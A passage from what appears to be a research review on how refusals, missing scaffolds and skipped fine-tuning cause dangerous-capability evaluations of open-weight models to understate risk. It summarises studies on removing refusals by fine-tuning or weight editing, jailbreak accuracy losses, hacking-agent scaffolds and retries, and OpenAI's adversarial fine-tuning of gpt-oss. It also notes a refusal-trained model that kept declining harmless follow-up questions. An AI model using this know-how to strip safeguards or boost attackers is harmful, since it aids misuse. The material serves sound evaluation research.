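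The researchers conclude that the safety gap widens as models get larger. That holds for Qwen up to 32 billion parameters, but the Llama results are less regular. The 8B model has a gap of 0.73, wider than either 70B model's, because the released version refused almost everything. The gap depends on both how much a model knows and how thoroughly its developer trained it to refuse, so a narrow gap doesn't show that a model is safe. Llama 3.1 70B has a narrower gap than the 8B model but scores higher without refusals.

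### How far to trust the score

The gap can be split into a part due to willingness and a part due to knowledge. If the subscript 1 marks the released version and 2 the version without refusals, then

gap = *a*₁(*c*₂ − *c*₁) + *c*₂(*a*₂ − *a*₁).

For Llama 3.1 405B, the second term is zero because accuracy did not change. In the models with directly edited weights, accuracy changed by at most two percentage points in each of the three subjects. Removing refusals gave these models no new knowledge and erased very little of what they had, so almost all of the gap comes from their willingness to answer.

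This result depends partly on how the researchers measured accuracy. They recorded whichever of the four options the model rated most probable as its first word, instead of reading its written answer, so they got an answer even when the model was about to refuse. This method is good at detecting lost knowledge, but it cannot show whether refusals would have lowered an ordinary score on the same questions, although Dombrowski and colleagues say that models rarely refuse such questions.

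Guessing also inflates the scores. A model that knows nothing gets about 25 per cent of four-option questions right, so it would score 0.25 for dangerous capability if it complied with every request. A standard correction replaces *a* with (*a* − 0.25)/0.75, which is zero for pure guessing and one for a perfect result. With this correction, the score without refusals drops only from 0.68 to 0.64 for Llama 3.1 405B, but from 0.38 to 0.28 for Llama 3.2 1B. The published measure therefore exaggerates the danger of small models the most.

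More seriously, nobody checked whether the answers to the harmful requests were correct. The formula instead uses accuracy on the proxy questions, which test only whether the model can recognise a fact, whereas the harmful requests are for advice. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their score is too high if models are worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones.

### Compliance is not correctness

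By choosing tasks with answers they can check, researchers can test how often a model that agrees to a task also does it correctly. In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) asked three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder to insert a common type of security flaw into safe programs, to produce training data for flaw detectors. Three analysis tools examined each result, and two of the researchers reviewed whatever the tools flagged. The 14-billion-parameter model, as released, refused every request, while the 3-billion-parameter model almost never refused.

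With refusals removed, all three models complied almost every time. The 14B model then succeeded in 88 to 97 per cent of cases and the 7B model in 89 to 90 per cent, but the 3B model in only 25 to 48 per cent. A tester who recorded only compliance would have rated the three models as equally dangerous. Refusals had hidden real ability in the 14B model but none in the 3B model, which had complied all along and often failed. This was a small feasibility study of one type of flaw in one family of models, so the percentages may not apply to other tasks.

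Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, worked in the opposite direction. They made Llama 3.1 models refuse harmless questions in biology and mathematics, then got around the refusals in eight ways and compared the answers with those of the original model. Their measure, the jailbreak tax, is the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

tax = (original accuracy − accuracy when the model answers) / original accuracy.

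The jailbreak tax, the accuracy a model loses when its refusals are bypassed, ranged from almost nothing to 92 per cent. Fine-tuning the refusals away largely preserved accuracy, as did one method that used only prompts. The largest losses came from attacks in which another language model rewrote the question to disguise it. Attacks that succeeded more often did not reliably produce better answers, and larger models did not lose less accuracy.

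This partly supports the multiplication in the safety gap study. The biology questions came from the same proxy benchmark, and after fine-tuning the models answered them about as well as if they had never learned to refuse. But Nikolić and colleagues had added these refusals themselves, and ordinary refusal training may be more deeply embedded. They also tested the existing refusals of a closed model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, by rewording mathematics problems to sound harmful. Some attacks made it answer more than 99 per cent of the time but reduced its accuracy by up to 26 per cent.

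Because of these losses, red teams, the testers who attack a model to find its weaknesses, may underestimate what the model knows. If they get past refusals with clever prompts and see poor answers, they may blame the model's lack of knowledge when the prompts have degraded its performance. Anyone who has the weights can avoid most of that loss by removing the refusals instead.

### What it costs to remove refusals

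Well before Meta released Llama 3.1, it was public knowledge that refusals were easy to remove. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) report that an "uncensored" version of the smallest Llama 2 model appeared online within two days of the original. They put the cost of removing refusals from the 70-billion-parameter version at about $200, compared with roughly $5 million in computing to train the model. In the same year, Qi and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals (as summarised by Dombrowski and colleagues). A hospital or firm adapting a model could therefore weaken its safeguards by accident and then publish the result. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues showed that refusals could be removed without retraining, by editing the weights. According to Carleo and colleagues,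 the edit worked on thirteen chat models with up to 72 billion parameters.

Developers who assessed models in 2024 thus had good reason to expect that attackers would use versions without refusals. Editing refusals out of a model's weights, commonly nicknamed "abliteration", has not consistently become harder with newer models. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compared recent open-weight models with their predecessors. After one type of edit, the newer model's refusal rate was 37 percentage points higher than the older model's in one family, but about one point lower in another.

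Removing refusals can also make a model worse at ordinary tasks. Dombrowski and colleagues asked each model 100 harmless trivia questions and had another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, rate the answers. They summarise the loss from fine-tuning intended to remove refusals as 10 to 30 percentage points, but their detailed results range from 5 to 23. The largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, had the smallest loss, falling from 97 to 92 per cent, while Llama 3.1 8B fell from 93 to 70.

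Editing the weights directly lowered ratings much less. Ratings stayed within two points of the original for every model except Qwen2.5 1.5B, which lost five. With only 100 questions, a difference of one or two points could easily be chance. However, the researchers did not manage to make a good version of Llama 3.1 405B by direct editing. Their software could not handle the model on their server of eight high-end graphics processors, so they compressed it and wrote separate code to fine-tune it. An attacker would therefore have needed more skill and hardware to remove refusals from this model, the most knowledgeable in the study, than from a 70B model, whose score without refusals was higher.

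Trivia questions may not detect subtler damage. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compared original and edited models from the Gemma and Qwen families on financial decisions. Given the same evidence, the edited models bet on a favourable outcome 7 to 12 percentage points more often. They also used fewer words expressing doubt when asked to criticise their own choices. Neither version predicted the market better than a coin toss. A user who asked an edited model whether a plan would work might get over-optimistic advice, even if the model's factual knowledge was intact.

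### Which tests refusals distorted

When a grader counts refusals as failures, the share of a model's ability that the test misses equals the share of the test's questions that the model refuses. For openly harmful biology requests, that share was 97 per cent for Llama 3.1 405B and 61 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B. For harmless proxy questions, it was close to zero, so removing refusals probably would not have turned Google's "low" result for Gemma 2's weapons knowledge into a high one.

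Many tests fall between these extremes, and small differences in context can move a test from one to the other. In Carleo and colleagues' study, the 7B model as released refused 73 per cent of requests based on one collection of programs but only 5 per cent of those based on another, although every request asked for the same kind of flaw. Nobody can tell from a test's subject alone how much refusals affected it, so testers need to count refusals and report them separately from wrong answers.

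A low rate of unsafe responses in one area is also poor evidence about another. Alibaba recorded no unsafe responses from its largest Qwen2 chat model to prompts about illegal behaviour. The largest model in the next generation, Qwen2.5 72B, complied with about 21 per cent of the harmful biology requests in Dombrowski and colleagues' tests. The models and questions differ, so this does not contradict Alibaba's result, but it would have been a mistake to take that result as reassurance about weapons.

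This question matters most for studies with human participants, such as Meta's exercise in planning chemical and biological attacks. Meta did not state whether it had removed refusals for that exercise. If it had not, the teams using the 405B model would have met far more refusals than those using the 70B model if they asked openly. Refusals might have hindered them little if they asked about ordinary laboratory work without revealing its purpose. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that developers should publish results from before and after they add safeguards. If Meta had published both for the planning study, outsiders could have seen how much of the null result came from refusals.

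### The 2023 hackathon with Llama 2

Gopal and colleagues recruited 17 participants around Boston, from non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, and asked them to play terrorists trying to obtain the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. The researchers chose this virus partly because existing immunity makes it unlikely to cause a severe pandemic today. Each participant put questions to both the refusal-trained version of Llama 2 70B and a version without refusals, and could also search the web.

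The 17 participants were told to make their malicious purpose obvious, and 11 followed this instruction closely. The refusal-trained version turned down almost every openly malicious request. After one refusal, it often declined later questions that were not openly malicious, which suggests that refusals in a long session can also deprive a user of answers the model would otherwise have given. The uncensored version nearly always tried to help, sometimes after a remark about ethics. All but one participant reported that it was much more helpful.

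The researchers checked the conversations against a private list of the information an attacker would need. No participant obtained all of it for any route to the virus within one to three hours, though one came very close. Invented references and other errors wasted a lot of their time. When participants missed an item, the researchers asked the uncensored model about it themselves, and it could supply the answer. But the researchers already knew what to ask and could recognise a wrong answer, so this doesn't show how much of the information in the weights a novice would obtain.

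*Propaganda or Science*, an essay published in late 2023, objects that the experiment had no control group using only the internet. The researchers had compiled their checklist from online resources and scientific publications, so the information was available without the model, but nobody knows how much of it the participants would have found by searching. Gopal and colleagues anticipated the objection. They claimed only that the model made complex material quicker and easier to use, not that it offered anything unavailable elsewhere, and they argued that ease affects what people attempt. *Propaganda or Science* answers that this is a theoretical argument about future models, for which the experiment provides almost no evidence.

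The objection is right about uplift. An experiment can measure ease of use, and a group with only a search engine would have provided the comparison. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* makes the same criticism of an earlier study by some of the same researchers, in which students with no scientific training questioned several chatbots. It adds that two later studies with internet-only groups found no statistically significant uplift, though like Meta's they may have been too small to detect a modest effect.

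The missing control group matters less for the narrower question of what refusals hid, because participants compared the two versions directly and the difference was large. But the design makes that difference harder to interpret. Participants used both versions side by side and could base their next question on either answer. One got the refusal-trained version to help by using a cover story that the uncensored version had suggested. The uncensored version had also received about $20 worth of extra training on virology papers. Gopal and colleagues state that this did not noticeably improve it, but *Propaganda or Science* points out that they added the statement in a revision and reported no comparison to support it. A cleaner experiment would have randomly assigned people to three groups: one with only the internet, one with the internet and the refusal-trained version, and one with the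 internet and a version altered only to remove refusals.

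## How much did missing tools and scaffolds hide?

A model that does not refuse a hacking task may still fail it because it lacks tools or a scaffold. The best-known measurement of this effect began with a test from Meta, *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), which gave language models short programs with security flaws and asked for an input that would exploit each flaw. Software generated many of the programs at random so that models could not recall the answers. The best performers included two of Meta's open-weight models, Llama 3 70B and CodeLlama 70B, along with OpenAI's closed GPT-4 Turbo, but no model did well. Most scored zero on buffer overflows, flaws that let a program write past the end of a block of memory and overwrite adjacent data. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that models at the time were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence.

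Two months later, in *Project Naptime*, Glazunov and Brand (2024) objected to how Meta had posed the task. They work at Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in software. Meta's prompt contained a program's entire source code and required a reply with a single field for the answer. The model could not write out any reasoning, run the program or revise an answer that was nearly right. Human researchers form a guess, test it and revise it, so Glazunov and Brand thought the format made the tasks unrealistically hard.

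Their scaffold, Naptime, let a model reason in writing and gave it a code browser, a Python interpreter and a debugger, which shows what a program is doing as it runs. Software checked each claimed solution automatically. A model could take up to 16 steps per attempt and start over up to 20 times. With Naptime, GPT-4 Turbo's score on buffer overflows rose from the 0.05 in Meta's paper to a perfect 1.00.

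### Tools, retries and a faulty test

Naptime changed several things at once, but Glazunov and Brand also repeated Meta's plain prompt 20 times, which helps separate the effect of tools from the effect of retries. The memory-corruption scores in this table come from a corrected version of the test, explained below.

| Model and test | Plain prompt, 1 attempt | Plain prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
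|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, buffer overflow | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, buffer overflow | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, buffer overflow | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, buffer overflow | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, memory corruption | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, memory corruption | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
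| Gemini 1.5 Flash, memory corruption | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, memory corruption | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.39 |

On buffer overflows, GPT-4 Turbo did far better in one attempt with Naptime than in 20 attempts without it. The 20 attempts earned a score of 0.20, which overstates what they achieved because Meta gave half credit for overwriting the right part of memory with the wrong value. Every success with the plain prompt was of this kind, so the model got half credit on about 40 per cent of the challenges and fully solved none. A model could earn half credit by giving an answer of roughly the right length, and Glazunov and Brand noticed that the GPT models did so more often than the Gemini models because their answers varied more.

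However, one attempt with Naptime can include several tries, since the model can run the program and revise an input that fails. Glazunov and Brand also did not test the reasoning, the Python interpreter and the debugger separately. Some of the jump from 0.02 to 0.71 may have come from letting the model reason before answering, which takes an attacker no effort.

The gain on memory corruption, a wider class of flaws, was smaller than the headline figures suggest. Glazunov and Brand reported a rise from 0.24 to 0.76, but 0.24 was the best score of any model in Meta's paper, and GPT-4 Turbo had scored only 0.16. When they added a standard tool that makes a program crash as soon as it misuses memory, GPT-4 Turbo's score on the plain prompt doubled to 0.32 because the test detected more of its successes. They then found that some of the programs had an unintended shortcut, a safety check that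 any unexpected character would trip. With the shortcut removed, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.32 in 20 plain attempts and 0.55 in 20 attempts with Naptime.

Naptime did not consistently help weaker models. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.21 on buffer overflows with Naptime and 0.19 without it. To use the scaffold, a model has to request the right code, write a working script, run the program and report the result. Glazunov and Brand observed that smaller models rarely did all of this in one attempt. But Gemini 1.5 Flash, the smaller of the two Gemini models, gained 0.27 on the corrected memory tests over 20 attempts, more than GPT-4 Turbo's 0.23.

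All four models in the table are closed. Glazunov and Brand limited their tests to models that had proved good at using tools, which left out Llama 3 70B and CodeLlama 70B. They tried models from Mistral, which publishes the weights of some of its models, but could not get the agent to run reliably through the company's online service. Naptime therefore shows that Meta's test underestimated some models, but does not measure how much it underestimated open-weight ones.

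Glazunov and Brand did not overturn Meta's conclusion either. They thought models still needed to improve substantially before they could make a real difference to a security researcher's daily work. Every test program contains a flaw that the attacker reaches by typing an input, whereas much of real research consists of finding the right place to look in a large system.

### What a better prompt can add

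The simplest improvement in the Naptime study was adding a sentence to the prompt that told the model to find a vulnerability in the program and exploit it. Meta's prompt had not mentioned that the model needed to exploit a flaw to get full marks, and Glazunov and Brand had at first left this out too. They added the sentence after reading the transcripts and seeing that the omission was holding back the smaller models. Gemini 1.5 Flash's score on buffer overflows over 20 attempts then rose from 0.26 to 0.72.

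The added sentence contains no expert knowledge, and any attacker would presumably have told the model the same thing from the start. The expertise was in reading the transcripts and noticing why the model was failing. Glazunov and Brand expected the same sentence to help GPT-3.5 Turbo but did not report testing this, so a poor prompt may partly explain that model's poor result with Naptime.

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) also shows how much a stronger model can depend on its instructions. The researchers built 15 websites with different security flaws and let agents attack them without saying which flaw each site had. GPT-4 had a web browser, a terminal, a Python interpreter and six public documents about web hacking. A detailed prompt encouraged it to be creative, follow promising strategies to the end and switch when one failed. GPT-4 broke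 into 11 of the 15 sites within five attempts.

When Fang and colleagues removed both the documents and the detailed instructions, GPT-4's success rate fell from 73 to 13 per cent (two sites). Removing the documents lowered the rate more than removing the instructions, and either change alone stopped GPT-4 from solving any of the hardest cases. The agent still had all its other tools, so a tester who supplied only those would have reported that GPT-4 could hack very little.

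Neither the documents nor the advice was secret, and the whole agent took as few as 85 lines of code. Fang and colleagues withheld their prompt and the list of documents to keep attackers from reusing them.

### An open-weight model and $36 of computing

The most detailed evidence for an open-weight model from 2024 comes from *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at Princeton University. It tested how much an attacker could improve an agent that ran Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in an existing scaffold for capture-the-flag challenges. The attacker was assumed to have eight GPU-hours on the H100, a data-centre graphics processor, which would cost less than $36, and no help from experts or a stronger model. The agent could learn only from its own attempts and whether they had succeeded.

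The main test consisted of 36 challenges from InterCode CTF, a public set taken from a competition for high-school students. Google had also used this set to test Gemma 2. Wei and colleagues' agent solved an average of 58 per cent of the challenges in one attempt of up to 20 rounds, each consisting of one action and its result. Their headline finding is that the budget raised this score by more than 40 per cent in relative terms, which puts it at 81 per cent or more.

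They tried five methods:

- *More attempts.* The agent starts again from the beginning until it succeeds or reaches a limit.
- *More rounds.* The agent can take more actions within one attempt.
- *Prompt rewriting.* After each failure, the model reads the transcript and adds advice to its own prompt about what to stop doing and what to try next.
- *Self-training.* The researchers fine-tune the model on its own successful solutions to a separate set of practice challenges.
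- *Workflow rewriting.* The model rewrites part of the scaffold's code, and the researchers keep the version that does best on the practice challenges.

Wei and colleagues also published the average number of challenges the agent failed under many of these conditions. Subtracting each average from 36 gives the average number it solved.

| Condition | Challenges solved, of 36 | Share |
|---|---|---|
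| One attempt, up to 10 rounds | 17.3 | 48% |
| One attempt, up to 20 rounds | 19.8 | 55% |
| One attempt, up to 30 rounds | 20.9 | 58% |
| One attempt after self-training (5 passes over the data) | 19.2 | 53% |
| One attempt after two workflow rewrites | 22.8 | 63% |
| Ten attempts, up to 20 rounds each | 29.0 | 81% |
| Ten attempts, with prompt rewriting after each failure | 29.3 | 81% |

The 20-round agent's score is 55 per cent here, not 58, because Wei and colleagues averaged slightly different sets of runs in different parts of the paper. A difference of one challenge in this table therefore doesn't mean much.

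Retries account for most of the improvement. *InterCode*, the paper that introduced the challenges in 2023, had already observed that people and agents can seldom solve one in a single attempt. *InterCode* (2023) describes the work as trial and error, so a test with only one attempt leaves out part of the normal method. But there is a limit to what retries can do. If the agent had a 58 per cent chance on every challenge, the pass@k formula would predict almost complete success after ten attempts:

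1 − (1 − 0.58)^10 ≈ 0.9998.

The actual figure was 81 per cent, because the challenges differ in difficulty. The agent solves some nearly every time and others almost never, and retrying helps little with the hard ones.

Wei and colleagues rate prompt rewriting as the most dangerous method because it finds solutions in fewer attempts. Its lead in their results is small. After five attempts, it leaves an average of 8.0 challenges unsolved, against 8.9 for plain retries, and after ten attempts, 6.7 against 7.0. It also uses more computing per attempt, so the full budget allows no more than 15 attempts with rewriting, compared with up to 33 plain ones.

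More rounds helped up to about 40, after which the agent gained nothing. It often got stuck repeating the same command. Rewriting the workflow let the agent solve about three more challenges. The new workflow eliminated formatting errors that had prevented the scaffold from reading the model's replies. These errors had made the original agent fail about three challenges in each run, and a tester could easily mistake those failures for a lack of hacking ability.

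The evidence on self-training is contradictory. Wei and colleagues write that the model did consistently better on the test challenges after training on just 33 successful solutions. But the trained agent did slightly worse than the original in a single attempt, according to their failure counts. Any gain from self-training was small, and the method used 7.1 of the eight GPU-hours.

The agent solved few of the harder challenges. With one attempt and up to 20 rounds, it averaged 6.5 of the 200 challenges in a university-level set, or about 3 per cent, and 2.6 of 40 in a professional-level set called Cybench. With up to 30 rounds, the averages were 6.8 and 2.5. Repeated attempts raised the scores on both sets, but Wei and colleagues tested the other three methods only on the high-school challenges. The 40 per cent gain they found therefore applies to tasks that the model could already solve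 more than half the time.

### Targets that do not allow free retries

The gain also depends on being able to start over. An attacker who has copied an encrypted file or a program can work on it privately and fail without consequence. But a live login page may lock the account after several wrong passwords, and a company's defenders may block an address after one suspicious request. Wei and colleagues therefore scored the agent separately on targets where earlier attempts affect later ones, counting only its first try.

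Repeated attempts and prompt rewriting are unavailable on such targets. The best single-attempt result in the table is 63 per cent, compared with 81 per cent when the agent could retry. More rounds may also help less on a live system, because the agent cannot undo an action that has changed the target or alerted its owner.

Attackers can sometimes get around this limit. They might find many systems with the same flaw and try each one once, or build a private copy of the target to practise on. Criminals who do not care which company they break into get another try with each new target, but an attacker after one well-defended organisation has fewer chances.

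Most capture-the-flag tests reset the challenge between attempts, so a high pass@k score can exaggerate the danger to live systems. Testers would need to report the single-attempt score as well as pass@k, because the single-attempt score can understate the danger to files and programs that the attacker already holds.

### How open-weight agents performed in 2024

Open-weight models did poorly in early studies even when they were given a scaffold, which suggests that they lacked more than scaffolding. In the website experiment, Fang and colleagues gave tools, documents and five attempts to eight open-weight models, including three sizes of Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B. None of them broke into any site, while OpenAI's older closed model GPT-3.5 broke into one.

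*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024), by the same group, repeated the comparison with known flaws in real software. Agents received the public description of each flaw and had to work out how to exploit it. GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws within five attempts, while GPT-3.5 and the same eight open-weight models exploited none. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only one, although it correctly identified a third of the flaws. Information about the target therefore helped GPT-4 more than any tool did in this test.

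There were no successes in 75 attempts, so if every attempt had the same chance of success, that chance was very probably below 4 per cent. In the website study, Fang and colleagues found that many of the open-weight models failed because they could not use the tools correctly. The exception was OpenChat 3.5, a small model with seven billion parameters, which used them properly and tried the right kind of attack a quarter of the time. It then failed to adapt when the website responded. Fang and colleagues expected further training to make open-weight models capable of hacking websites.

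Other features of the experiments may have made the open-weight models look worse. In the study of known flaws, the OpenAI models ran on OpenAI's own software for agents, while the others used a general-purpose framework. At least five of the eight open-weight models were ordinary chat or instruction-tuned versions, so refusals like those in the 2023 hackathon may have added to their failures.

By August 2024, open-weight models were solving some professional-level challenges. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models on 40 tasks from recent hacking competitions. For each task, it recorded the fastest human team's time, which ranged from two minutes to nearly 25 hours. The scaffold prompted the models to reflect, plan and keep a log before issuing each command. The last column of this table gives results when the researchers also split each task into smaller questions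 and gave them to the model in order.

| Model | Weights | Tasks solved alone, of 40 | Tasks solved with guidance, of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Closed | 7 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 5 | 7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Closed | 4 | 5 |
| OpenAI o1-preview | Closed | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Open | 3 | 6 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | Open | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Closed | 3 | 2 |
| Llama 3 70B | Open | 2 | 3 |

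Llama 3.1 405B and Mixtral 8x22B matched Gemini 1.5 Pro and came within four tasks of the best closed model. Refusals barely affected the ranking. Zhang and colleagues saw some refusals in early prompt trials, so they told the models that they were cybersecurity experts assessing a system for weaknesses. After that, only the two Claude models refused anything.

Each model had only one attempt of 15 steps, could read only 6,000 tokens (roughly 4,500 words) at a time, and saw only its last three exchanges. A model working on a long program could easily lose track of what it had learned. Guiding questions doubled the number of tasks Llama 3.1 405B solved, from three to six out of 40, the largest increase of any model. This suggests that it could carry out some steps it could not plan for itself. But the questions also gave away part of the solution, and a difference of three tasks could be luck.

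### Did scaffolds help open-weight models as much as closed ones?

Zhang and colleagues compared four scaffolds, but only on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. With three attempts per task, Claude solved seven tasks in the standard scaffold and eight when it had either a more realistic terminal or web search. GPT-4o also solved seven in the standard scaffold, but only four with the terminal and six with web search. Extra tools give a model more options but also more ways to go wrong, so a single scaffold can't measure what every model can do.

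The most striking improvement from simple methods also involved closed models. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024), Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies the dangerous capabilities of AI, solved 95 per cent of the InterCode challenges. Earlier studies had reported 29, 40 and 72 per cent, but these figures are a poor baseline because the studies used different models and excluded different challenges. The 29 per cent, for instance, came from Google's older Gemini 1.0.

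Palisade's runs with GPT-4o allow a fairer comparison. In a basic loop with ten actions, GPT-4o solved 26 of 85 challenges in one attempt and 43 within ten attempts. The researchers then let it write down its reasoning before each command, take 30 turns and see its full history. They also installed common security tools and had OpenAI's o1-preview write a plan partway through. This agent solved 81 challenges within five attempts. When GPT-4o wrote the plan itself, the agent solved 79, so the stronger planner made little difference.

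Some of this success may reflect memory. When Turtayev and colleagues told the agent to submit answers without working on the challenges, it got nine right, seven of them within a turn or two. The researchers thought these challenges might be easy, but they suspected that the model had seen part of the set in training. They still believed that most of the improvement was real. Memory alone would not explain why the same model did so much worse in the basic loop.

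In another of their comparisons, the smaller, weaker GPT-4o-mini chose the actions while o1-preview still did the planning. This agent solved 71 challenges, compared with the 43 that GPT-4o had solved in ten attempts with the basic loop. On easy tasks, a good scaffold can matter more than a better model. But o1-preview, a closed model, also contributed to the result. Wei and colleagues ruled out such help in their study because it makes it harder to tell how much of the danger comes from the model under test.

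The two studies allow a rough comparison of how much retries alone help open-weight and closed models on challenges from the same set. Going from one attempt to ten raised the success rate of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B from 58 to 81 per cent, GPT-4o from 30 to 50 per cent, and GPT-4 from 47 to 62 per cent. The Qwen agent had more rounds per attempt, a different scaffold and a smaller selection of challenges, so its success rates can't be compared with those of the GPT models. But the gains were similar, at 23, 20 and 15 percentage points, with no sign that open-weight models benefit less from retries.

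*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It found that extra computing during a task improved hacking scores for only some models. Two of the clearest cases were Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek's v4 Flash.

Tools and planning are harder to judge because none of these studies of 2024 models gave an open-weight and a closed model the same scaffold upgrade and compared the gains, though OpenAI has since tried scaffolds on its open-weight gpt-oss. These studies do suggest that a model needs a certain level of skill with tools before a scaffold helps. GPT-4 Turbo had that skill, while GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly did not. Most of the open-weight models that Fang and colleagues tested, which dated from 2023 or early 2024, also lacked it, but at the end of 2024 Qwen2.5-Coder-32B had enough for easy challenges.

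Llama 3.1 405B probably lies between these cases. In the ransomware test, Wan and colleagues gave it tools and many attempts, but not the help with reasoning, planning and memory that had helped GPT-4o a lot on the high-school challenges. Zhang and colleagues gave it a simple form of all three when they tested it on Cybench. Working alone, it solved only tasks that the fastest human teams had finished in nine minutes or less.

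## How much can fine-tuning for a dangerous skill add?

An attacker who has removed a model's refusals and given it tools can also train it on the dangerous subject. Neither Meta nor Google reported trying this on the models they assessed in 2024. OpenAI did this before publishing gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight family. OpenAI's *gpt oss*, the web version of the safety report on these models, explains that a rigorous assessment of open weights should cover the changes a malicious party could feasibly make, including fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues published the results for gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, on 5 August 2025.

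### The attacker that OpenAI simulated

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who understands machine learning well, can collect specialist data and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but could train gpt-oss much further. To simulate this attacker, the researchers used OpenAI's own system for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI trains its reasoning models with the same system, so the simulated attacker probably had better methods than most real attackers with the same budget.

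In the first part of the training, the researchers rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model did about as well as before on a general science benchmark. In the second part, they trained the model for biology and, separately, for hacking.

For biology, the model practised searching the web while reasoning and answering questions from public and private collections. In early trials, it fell furthest short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the researchers had another OpenAI model, o3, insert errors into existing protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them. They note that assembling some of this material took more expertise than a novice is likely to have.

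For hacking, the model practised on 264 capture-the-flag challenges in a terminal with standard security tools. It could also browse the web, apart from sites that contained solutions. The researchers kept a separate set of professional-level challenges for the final test.

The researchers compared the results with those of o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" danger threshold in both biology and hacking. They used a helpful-only version of o3 for biology and the released version, which refused only 0.7 per cent of the time, for hacking. The biology comparison also included three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. The researchers used jailbreaks to get past these three models' refusals but did not fine-tune them or give them a browser.

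### Scores in biology

OpenAI used four main tests:

- *Tacit Knowledge*: multiple-choice questions about know-how that specialists rarely write down.
- *Gryphon Free Response*: questions that call for long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat.
- *ProtocolQA*: 108 short-answer questions about what went wrong in a published laboratory protocol.
- *TroubleshootingBench*: similar questions about protocols that scientists had used themselves and that are not available online.

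The model scores below are percentages from an online summary of the study by Wallace and colleagues. They agree with the paper's text except on Tacit Knowledge, where the fine-tuned gpt-oss scores one point above o3 in the paper but one point below it in the summary.

| Model | Tacit Knowledge | Gryphon Free Response | ProtocolQA | Troubleshooting-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss as released | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
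| Refusals removed | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| Refusals removed, browsing added | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| The same, plus further biology training | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| o3, helpful-only, with browsing | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| Human experts | 80 | about 20 | 54 | 36.4 |

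The expert scores are calculated in different ways. On Tacit Knowledge, 80 per cent is the score for the experts' most common answers taken together. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also reports that an individual expert at the 80th percentile scored 63 per cent, and every model in the table scored higher than that. On ProtocolQA, the median expert scored 42 per cent, well above the fine-tuned gpt-oss.

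Subtracting each gpt-oss row from the next shows how many points each step added.

| Step | Tacit Knowledge | Gryphon Free Response | ProtocolQA | Troubleshooting-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals | −1.0 | +62.5 | −4.0 | +0.7 |
| Adding web browsing | +8.4 | +4.4 | +3.1 | +0.9 |
| Further biology training | +0.3 | +4.6 | +2.6 | +1.1 |

Averaged over the four tests, removing refusals added nearly 15 points, browsing about 4 and the further biology training about 2. The 15-point gain comes entirely from Gryphon Free Response, where the released model refused to answer and scored zero. On the other three tests, whose questions are harmless, the released model rarely refused, and removing refusals slightly lowered its average score. Wallace and colleagues also attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding the browsing tool.

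Browsing is a tool, so this part of the gain should partly be counted as an effect of scaffolds and tools. The figures do not separate the benefit of having a browser from any benefit of training the model to use one. The last step comes closest to teaching a dangerous skill, and it added little. It added 2.6 points, or about three questions out of 108, on ProtocolQA, for which the researchers had built training data specially. The share of the gain attributed to each step also depends on the order of the steps.

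The two steps that helped most were removing refusals and giving the model a browser. They are also the easiest to copy, because removing refusals is cheap and many agent frameworks include a browser. An attacker with far less than the assumed budget could probably have obtained most of the gain in biology, though perhaps less cleanly.

### Outside tests and the comparison with other open models

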